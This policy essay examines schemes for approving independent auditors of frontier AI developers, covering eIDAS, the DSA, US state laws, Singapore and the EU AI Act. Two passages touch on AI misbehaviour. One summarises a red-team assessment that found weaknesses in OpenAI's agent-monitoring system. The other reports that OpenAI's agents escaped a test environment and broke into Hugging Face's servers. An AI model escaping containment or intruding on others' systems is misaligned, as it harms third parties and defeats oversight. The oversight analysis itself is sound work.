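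The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

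### Compared with eIDAS

| | eIDAS | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor? | A national accreditation body | Nobody; the law sets conditions | Nobody; the law requires independence |
| Common criteria | Precise legal duties and ETSI standards, binding since 2025 | The law's wording, often with the platform's own definitions | A formula with no pass mark |
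| Does an authority read the reports? | Yes, and it must decide on the provider's status | The Commission receives them but need not decide anything | Employers post a summary and need not send the city a report |

The lack of standards explains many of the problems with the DSA audits. Platforms supplied their own benchmarks, auditors passed vague obligations with comments, and nobody can compare the results properly. Accreditation alone would not have fixed this, though an accreditor could have objected to auditors that took their criteria from the client.

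They do not explain the gaps where the Commission was investigating. Those gaps came from the industry group's guidance, and the Commission could have told auditors to fill them. Nor do they explain why X could ignore one auditor and hire another. Farol can change assessors too, but the supervisory body would still see the unfavourable report and could order its own audit. The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but on other grounds, for breaching transparency rules.

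In New York, standards were a smaller part of the problem. Auditors had a formula that a spreadsheet can calculate, whereas no one has such a formula for a frontier model's ability to help build weapons. The law still produced only 18 reports from 391 employers. Its narrow definition let employers exempt themselves, and enforcement was poor, as shown by the difference between finding one violation and finding 17 among the same companies. An ISO standard for bias audits would not have fixed either problem. The objection that audits must wait for standards therefore applies much more to the DSA than to New York.

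### Did the audits help standards to form?

Most DSA auditors adopted ISAE 3000, an existing international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. It covers planning, evidence and reporting, but does not specify how quickly a platform should answer a complaint. By the second round, most reports contained a table of conclusions for each obligation, which had been unusual in the first.

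The audits also made the platforms' private benchmarks public. Outsiders learned from the first round that Facebook allowed itself 72 hours to handle a complaint "without undue delay". Regulators and campaigners can now argue that 72 hours is too long, or that seven violations are too many. Holznagel counts this disclosure among the most useful results of the audits.

The Commission has set most of the standards for what platforms must do. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, under which, for example, a platform cannot rely on users to state their own age. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared themselves with these guidelines in their 2026 reports, which they had not done a year earlier. Voluntary codes are also becoming audit criteria. Some audits in 2025 included the code on hate speech, and in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*,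 Compact expects the code on disinformation to follow in the third round. It is unclear how much the audits contributed to these standards, because the Commission could also draw on its own investigations and dozens of information requests.

When they set their own rules, the auditors agreed most clearly on when to withhold an opinion, a rule that protects auditors more than it helps the public. New York City set the formula before the audits began, but Groves and colleagues found that practitioners still disagreed about the basic definitions after it took effect.

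Audits can therefore supply material for standards, but a public authority has to turn that material into rules. For frontier AI, the authority could require auditors to publish the benchmark behind each conclusion and say who chose it. If one developer defined "significant help" with a weapon as a 10 per cent improvement in a trial and another as 50 per cent, the authority would see the difference in the first round of audits and could set a common figure for the second.

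## Can AI auditors be independent and get the access they need?

X could replace the auditor that failed it because the DSA lets platforms choose and pay their auditors. Trust-service providers also choose and pay theirs under eIDAS, so a similar system for AI would start with the same conflict of interest, however good its standards were. It would also need enough auditors, with access to what they are auditing.

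### How eIDAS limits the conflict

Farol's assessor has a reason to be lenient, since Farol can hire someone else next time. Several rules reduce the temptation. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard that assessors must meet, bars assessors from advising clients on the services being certified, and someone who took no part in the audit must decide whether to issue the certificate. The accreditor can withdraw a lenient assessor's accreditation, and the assessor would then lose all its clients. Farol also cannot hide a bad report by changing assessors, because the supervisory body sees the report and can order another audit.

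Trust-service providers still pay their own assessors, but the EU has 266 qualified providers, so no single client matters much to an assessor. An assessor with 20 similar clients would lose 5 per cent of its revenue if one left, so it has little reason to risk its accreditation to keep that client.

An auditor of frontier AI has far fewer possible clients. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of who audits high-risk industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) assumed a market of six developers, two with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth each. If audit spending were split the same way, even an auditor that worked for all six would lose a quarter of its revenue by offending one of the two largest.

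Most auditors would be more exposed than that. Suppose Marlpit has two clients, each paying €1 million a year, and finds that one of them broke its own safety framework. If it reports this and the client leaves, Marlpit loses half its income. If Marlpit hides the finding, it may lose its approval, but only if someone finds out.

An auditor can also depend on a developer without charging it anything. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre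 with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and in a field this small almost every expert has friends at a developer. The point about revocation is harder to answer, because an evaluator that loses its access also loses much of what makes its work valuable. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer even if donors pay its salaries.

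AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also says evaluators should have full editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company, and California's AB 1405 also contains independence rules. But a developer could follow all of these rules and still drop an evaluator after an unfavourable report.

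### Other ways to pay

Developers could pay into a common fund, which would pay auditors a fixed fee whatever they found. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, so auditing six developers twice a year would cost at least $12 million. The companies could easily afford this. But if each developer still chose its auditor, Marlpit would have to please its clients to get work the following year.

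An authority could also assign the auditors. According to Stein and colleagues, auditors who want a company to choose them again tend to be lenient, while those appointed by a public body have more reason to do good work. They suggest that the authority choose from a pool of firms according to expertise.

An experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence for this approach. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whom Stein and colleagues cite on auditors' independence, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully than those under the old system, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed. Measuring factory pollution is also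 easier than assessing a frontier model.

Having the authority assign auditors also has drawbacks. Public tendering is slow, though the authority could agree terms with a pool of auditors in advance. If only one approved group can test models for biological-weapons risks, the authority has nobody else to assign. The authority also becomes the client that Marlpit needs to please, which could be a problem if the government wants a domestic developer to do well.

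The third option, public funding, would keep developers' money out of audits altogether, but taxpayers would pay to check some very rich companies, and a government could cut the budget at any time. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that the field lacks sustainable funding and says the field cannot reach the necessary scale without it.

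The best combination seems to be a compulsory levy on developers and an authority that assigns the auditors. A developer should be able to object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as recent work for a competitor, but not because the auditor was strict in a previous audit.

### What auditors need to see

A toy laboratory can buy a rattle in a shop. An AI auditor depends on the developer for most of its evidence, and different questions require different kinds:

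| What the auditor wants to know | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Can the model help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon? | A version with few or no safeguards, and a large computing budget |
| Do the safeguards work? | The version that customers use, and a list of weaknesses the developer already knows about |
| What does the model do inside the company? | Records of internal use, including of models not yet on sale |
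| Did the developer follow its safety framework? | Test results, records of decisions, and private conversations with staff |
| Could someone steal the model? | Visits to offices and data centres, and records of who has access |

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the project. The report divides access to a model into three levels. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers and some basic documents. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as its raw reasoning, and may let the evaluator retrain the model on new data. "White-box" access covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

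Deeper access allows better tests, but it also means a thief could steal more and a careless evaluator could leak more. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could tamper with how the model behaves. Even black-box access carries some risk, since a rival could train a copy on the model's answers. Their remedies include secure environments from which nobody can export files, credentials that expire automatically, and background checks on evaluators. These are ordinary computer security precautions, so the risk of leaks is a reason to control access rather than refuse it.

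Their categories cover the model, its data and the machines it runs on, but not interviews with staff. An auditor could therefore have white-box access and still not learn that the safety team had objected to a release.

The EU's Code of Practice commits developers to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Nobody has defined "sufficient", and Hurel and colleagues found that access decisions "remain ad hoc". They also cite research showing that some large developers gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

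Access is less of a problem under eIDAS, because a trust-service provider that keeps auditors out of its server room gets no certificate and so no qualified status. A frontier developer, by contrast, can usually sell its model even if auditors haven't seen everything. Accreditation would not change this, since an accreditor has power only over auditors. A law would have to give approved auditors a right of access, or withhold something the developer wants until they have been given access.

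The Frontier Model Forum takes a narrower view. It says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal work rather than replace it, and that assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary". Its report does not cover audits of legal compliance. Minimal access is sensible when a company hires a specialist to answer one question, but an auditor that sees only what it needs for an agreed question is unlikely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

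### Three weeks at OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an unusually deep assessment. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee each from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitoring system's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses that a company's own safety staff have missed.

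The assessment was still small, at roughly 30 person-days. It covered a single system as it stood on 21 July and excluded changes OpenAI was already making. Its access to code and staff resembled that of an AAL-2 audit, but it lasted only as long as a short AAL-1 audit. An approval scheme would need to record both access and duration, because a team could also spend three weeks only sending questions to a model.

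The full 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and Rein and Kaufman published a shorter account. There are good reasons to keep such a report confidential, but under eIDAS a public authority would at least have received all of it. Frontier AI needs a public authority to receive such reports in full more than it needs them to be published in full.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR raises the same issue. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Readers cannot tell whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing to Anthropic. An authority with the unredacted report could check,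 and METR could at least state how many passages it had removed and on what subjects.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible. Altman's promise and the accord were both voluntary, so OpenAI could largely decide what counted as keeping them.

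### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

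The three dismissed researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

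OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to fire someone who leaks its secrets, including to an auditor who doesn't need them. But if employees don't know which conversations with an auditor could get them fired, they will probably say as little as possible.

A law on AI audits could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the developer and the auditor to agree in writing, before each audit, on what staff may share and through which channel. Anything an employee said within those limits would be protected, and the auditor would have to keep it confidential. If the two sides disagreed about the limits, the authority would decide.

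### How many organisations can do this work?

By late November 2026, at least six outside organisations had worked or agreed to work as evaluators for OpenAI or Anthropic: METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Goodfire, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic. Hurel and colleagues also name Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, and AVERI, which works on auditing. Including Transluce, the list comes to ten organisations.

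Others work with less publicity or in other countries, so perhaps 15 to 30 organisations could do some part of a frontier audit, and probably fewer than five could lead a whole one. These are rough guesses, but the Frontier Model Forum also reported in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says that a new Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist.

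The number of people matters more than the number of organisations. Stein and colleagues estimate that gathering evidence on a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors. If the six companies that signed the White House accord were each audited for three threats at the same time, the audits could require as many as 216 people, while METR's team at Anthropic has six.

Accreditation could make the shortage worse by driving out small groups. Suppose accreditation costs Marlpit €150,000 in the first year for fees, written procedures and a quality manager. That is 7.5 per cent of its €2 million revenue, before it has paid for secure premises or liability insurance. The same expense would be trivial for a firm like EY. Large firms are also more likely to have other business with developers, since many advise clients on using AI.

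But large firms can dominate without accreditation, as they did in the first DSA audits. Accreditation may even help Marlpit, because a developer or insurer that has never heard of it could check that it is approved. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a commercial auditor, argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

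The authority could keep costs down by charging fees in proportion to revenue and by approving small groups for a single type of test. A large firm could then manage an audit while specialists did the technical work. The specialists would need the right to publish their own conclusions, so that the lead auditor could not soften their findings to keep the client.

### Should public bodies do the most sensitive tests?

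A government could also do some of the auditing itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, eight American and one European, covering subjects from aircraft to company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the information was sensitive, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, and failures could badly hurt outsiders. For aircraft, officials help design the audits, gather evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials mainly oversee the auditors.

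On this pattern, public bodies or specialists they appoint should run the tests that need deep access to a model or could reveal how to make a weapon. Officials can hold security clearances, a law can give them a right of access, and they don't depend on the developer for business. Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits, most security audits and simple tests of a model's abilities to private auditors under public oversight.

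Staffing a public body to audit AI would be expensive. In a first, rough estimate, Stein and colleagues conclude that such a body in the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditors, mostly technical specialists. They count about 1,800 public staff for American aviation and 1,200 for medical devices. Adjusted to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, those figures become 600 to 900 and 100 to 200.

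Those numbers are the first argument against public auditors, because governments hire slowly and would have to compete with developers' salaries. Public bodies also find it harder to change their methods quickly, a serious drawback in a field that moves this fast. The study describes who audits each industry but not how well they do it, so it doesn't show that public auditors find more problems.

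A public body's priorities can also change with the government. Hurel and colleagues note that the American institute for testing AI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shifted its focus to national security in 2025, including the risks from adversaries' AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum wants several organisations to examine each developer and to say where they disagree. If a single public body did all the sensitive tests, nobody else would be in a position to catch its mistakes.

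Testing by a public body is at least feasible, since the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. A government without such an institute could appoint specialists from groups like SecureBio, give them security clearances and pay them itself. The Belgian list could then reserve deep biological-weapons tests for a public laboratory and at least one appointed group. Each would test the same model separately and send its report to the authority.

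## Which schemes for approving AI auditors exist now?

Most of the schemes that governments set up or announced in 2025 and 2026 check auditors only lightly, check them late, or don't check them at all. The White House lets companies choose their own auditors. Illinois law sets conditions for auditors, but nobody confirms in advance that an auditor meets them. California will open a register of auditors by 2029 and plans a separate designation for those with proven expertise. Singapore already accredits firms that test AI applications. The EU designates the assessors who certify high-risk AI systems in much the same way as it approves auditors of trust-service providers, but these assessors have no role in judging frontier models.

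### The White House Accord

Of the existing schemes, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 has the fewest rules and the earliest deadline. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the companies set dates for four goals of this "nonbinding" accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. The companies are to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

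The accord's reported terms do not limit who may act as auditor, which Desai criticized. A company could choose a non-profit such as METR, an accounting firm, or a consultancy that already works for it and still keep its promise. No authority has to approve the auditor, and there is no list of approved auditors.

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first contracts cannot specify those standards as the audit criteria. A careful auditor could insist on a clause that adds the standards once they exist, but a less careful one could agree to a narrow task in December and do only that.

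The accord should put auditors to work at the companies in early 2027, a year before any American state requires them.

### Illinois requires the audit but doesn't approve the auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers, under a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an independent audit of the developer's compliance, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

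The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an auditor each year. It defines this as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

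The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. The section also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The audit largely covers process, so an auditor could find a developer fully compliant even if its framework sets its thresholds too high.

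The Illinois Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This wording is generous. A large accounting firm that has brought in a few such specialists for earlier work could argue that it qualifies, even if it plans to send mostly accountants to the next audit.

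Marlpit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a settled meaning in financial auditing but not in frontier AI auditing. Marlpit would probably use a general assurance standard, as most of the DSA auditors did, and write the technical part itself.

The independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's result. The audit provisions do not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services or limit how many years it may audit the same developer. The audit report must describe any conflicts of interest of the people who worked on it.

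The Act's provisions on auditor access are stronger than any in the White House Accord. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. In return, the developer may impose security measures, such as banning copying, restricting note-taking and making auditors read documents on its premises. These measures are reasonable for documents that describe how a model's weights could be stolen, but a developer could also use them to slow down an audit it dislikes.

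Illinois officials will see less of an auditor's report than a European supervisory body does. Farol has to send its supervisory body the assessor's report within three working days. An Illinois developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security-related details. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

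Only the attorney general can enforce the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum penalties for a developer that skips its audit as $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. It describes no penalty for an auditor that does the job badly. If the attorney general thought Marlpit was incompetent, the most likely course would be to sue the developer for hiring it, after the audit was over. The audit provisions don't create an approval that the state could refuse Marlpit before the audit or revoke afterwards.

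Illinois can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that imposes equivalent duties, including independent audits and the reporting of serious incidents. Developers may then comply with it instead of the state law. A voluntary accord with no rules on auditors seems unlikely to qualify.

### California's register does not test competence

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only those on the register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit".

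To register, Marlpit would pay an annual fee and give its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It would also submit its operating procedure, naming the standards it applies and explaining the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though it could black out trade secrets. The Act does not require the agency to judge these answers before issuing a registration number, so an auditor with no accreditation and poor methods could register by describing them honestly.

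The Act requires competence only once an auditor is registered. The people Marlpit assigns to an audit must together have the knowledge and skills to do it, and Marlpit must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Marlpit itself decides whether its team is good enough, though the agency can investigate if somebody complains. The agency may also adopt further professional standards, including on competence, so a later regulation could make the scheme more demanding.

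The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not assess its own work, or take on a client if it has an interest or relationship likely to impair its objectivity. It may not assign anyone who held a position of responsibility at the client, in the area under audit, in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or discuss a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final Act lets them discuss one the day after the audit ends, so they still have some reason to please the client during the audit.

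The Act treats licensed accountants differently from other auditors. If they follow their own profession's rules, the Act deems them to have met its independence requirements. It also deems them to have met its requirements for the report's contents, provided the report covers the required subjects. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. A firm like EY would therefore answer mainly to a board whose expertise is in accounting, while Marlpit would answer to the agency.

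Auditors need to register only for covered audits, which assess internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Marlpit would probably not need to register to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, unless the test formed part of such an audit. The Act does not require any company to have an audit, but a frontier developer that wants an outsider to check its compliance with California law will have to use a registered auditor.

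The public will see each auditor's number and the information it supplied, which the auditor must update within 90 days of any important change. The Act doesn't require the agency to show when a registration began or ended, or to keep former auditors on the page. Someone who reads an old audit report in 2032 may not find the auditor listed, and may be unable to tell whether it closed, stopped paying or lost its registration for misconduct. The agency must keep complaints while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, but the Act does not require it to publish them.

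The agency can remove an auditor for any violation of the Act, after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal. It can also refer the case to the attorney general.

The register must carry a prominent statement that California does not endorse the auditors on it. Auditors must also display their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits. A customer who sees only the advertisement will miss the disclaimer and may well take the official number for a sign of quality.

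### California's designation for experts

The governor signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). This law does address competence. It creates a status called independent verification organisation for AI auditors that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems.

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit qualifications that show its competence, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its answers. When writing the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an organisation can assess risks and choose suitable measures, has enough technical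 staff and is free from the client's control, and how it handles conflicts of interest. Clients may pay the organisation market rates but may not tie payment to the result.

The law lets the applicant propose its own methods and has a public body judge them. This resembles eIDAS before 2025, when each assessor could use its own scheme and an accreditor evaluated it. The comparison holds only if the agency can hire people who know enough to reject a poor method. The Business Software Alliance complained that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors, and the final law still leaves such thresholds to the agency.

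The agency must convene working groups to help with the criteria, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but they would be helping to decide who may examine their own employers. Including competitors may limit the harm from this conflict of interest, since companies would probably object to a rule that favoured a rival.

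The suspension procedures must cover six kinds of problem, including false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity belongs on the list because an auditor that holds a developer's secrets is an attractive target for thieves. Each designated organisation must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

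The law lacks two things that anyone used to a trusted list would expect. It sets no deadline for the first designation, so the agency could publish its criteria on time and approve nobody for years. It also requires the agency to publish the criteria but not the names of the organisations it designates. It would be odd for the agency to designate experts without naming them, and it could easily list them on its website anyway.

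Developers have little legal reason to use a designated organisation, because they don't have to hire one and the legal protection for doing so weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The earliest AI version of the bill, in 2025, would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved organisation had certified its model. A later version replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

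The change protects people harmed by a model that passed a weak audit. The original defence would have given developers generous protection before anyone knew how good the audits would be. But a status with almost no legal effect may attract few applicants. Farol stood to gain a legal privilege from its audit, whereas Marlpit would apply mainly for prestige, unless insurers or large customers start asking for designated auditors.

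### Virginia studies, Britain builds a profession

Virginia is at an earlier stage than California. Its HB 797 orders a study of licensing, so it does not grant auditors any status or impose duties on developers.

The British government considered accreditation but decided to start with a different approach. In September 2025 its technology department published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for outside checks on AI systems. The argument for accreditation was that Britain already has a respected accreditor, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits laboratories and certifiers in many industries. But an accreditor needs standards to assess firms against, and those for AI assurance were still immature.

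The roadmap therefore favoured professional certification or registration of individual auditors, but only as a later step. Its immediate plan was to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills an AI auditor needs, and guidance on what information auditors should get from companies. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. None of these measures approves auditors or creates a public list of them.

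Certifying people has one clear advantage in a field this small. When Marlpit's only two experts on protecting model weights left, the firm's approval for that work immediately lost its value, whereas personal certificates would have gone with them. But customers would learn less from personal certificates about whether Marlpit keeps its files safe or lets its managers overrule its testers.

Britain has gone ahead with accreditation for the one kind of AI audit that has settled standards. In November 2025, two months after the roadmap, a company release on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), announced that UKAS had accredited BSI to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Ordinary accreditation therefore works for AI when a written standard sets out what to assess.

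### Singapore has already accredited five firms

Singapore announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and launched it on 14 October, without waiting for an international standard. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the first five firms in the programme are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme. The programme is for companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, according to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. A firm that sells only a testing product cannot apply.

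The foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's *Starter Kit*, a guide to testing applications built on large language models for safety and reliability. It reviews the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and checks whether its declared business matches what it can do. The firm must also commit to doing business in Singapore.

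Each accreditation covers a documented scope. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports a warning from IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, that an accredited firm may not be able to test every type of AI system. A bank that wants to test a customer-service chatbot should therefore check whether a firm's accreditation covers chatbots.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again. The short term suits a field that changes quickly, because the foundation can raise its requirements each year without withdrawing existing accreditations. Firms pay no application or accreditation fee, which removes one of the costs that could drive small groups out of the market. Somebody still has to pay for the assessments, though, and a scheme that depends on a public budget may be harder to expand than one that charges fees.

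The foundation acknowledges that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. The tests cover an agreed set of risks at one moment, but not later changes to the system or problems that arise when a company connects it to other software. The company that uses the system is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The programme differs from European accreditation, whose rules keep the accreditor from having a stake in who succeeds. The AI Verify Foundation offers accredited firms introductions to possible customers, and one of its stated aims is to increase the supply of testing firms. It may assess every applicant fairly, but a body that wants the market to grow has some reason not to turn firms away.

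The programme does not cover frontier developers either. It accredits firms to test applications, such as a hospital's chatbot, not to assess whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Its guidelines had also begun to lag behind the technology by the time it launched. On launch day, IMDA published a separate guide for testing AI agents, prepared with government agencies and more than 20 companies that use or test AI. The new guide covers the steps an agent takes as well as its final output. The foundation's criteria cite the older guide for language-model applications as an example, so a customer who wants an agent tested would need to ask which guide the firm's accreditation was based on.

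Singapore is also trying to make its testing approach an international standard. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming (simulated attacks), according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If other countries adopt it, they could accredit testers against the same document. Singapore would then have introduced accreditation before common standards, as the EU did under eIDAS. The AI Verify Foundation plans to keep refining the programme as testing practices change.

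### The EU designates assessors for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act contains the scheme closest to eIDAS. A firm that wants to certify high-risk AI systems applies to a notifying authority in its own country. The firm must be competent, independent of the companies it assesses, and insured. It usually shows this with a certificate from the national accreditation body, but it may submit other documents instead. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm has an accreditation certificate and two months if it doesn't. If nobody objects, the firm becomes a notified body.

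Accreditation isn't compulsory, but it shortens the waiting time because other governments trust a firm sooner if an accreditor has already examined it.

The Commission lists notified bodies, and what each may assess, in a public database called NANDO. The database also records notifications that a country has withdrawn, so a relying party can find out that a firm used to have the status. The authority must keep monitoring the firm, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation if it no longer meets the requirements. The Act also sets out which of the firm's certificates remain valid after a withdrawal and who takes over its files. California and Illinois have no comparable system for AI auditors.

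Under the Act, however, most developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will assess their own products instead of using a notified body. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Their makers can also assess their own products if they follow official standards in full, but must use a notified body if those standards do not exist, much as toy makers must. AI that is part of a product with its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment that law requires.

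These rules were due to apply to systems such as recruitment software from August 2026, but the amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. Firms can already apply to become notified bodies, but few clients have a pressing reason to hire one until those dates.

### Frontier models take another route in the EU

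Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models. For the most capable ones, the EU relies on the developer's own assessment, the Code of Practice and the Commission's power to investigate.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to having independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must know the relevant risk, have experience testing models, and be able to keep information secure. The developer decides whether they meet these conditions, and no authority approves them first. In this respect the Code is closer to the Illinois scheme than to eIDAS.

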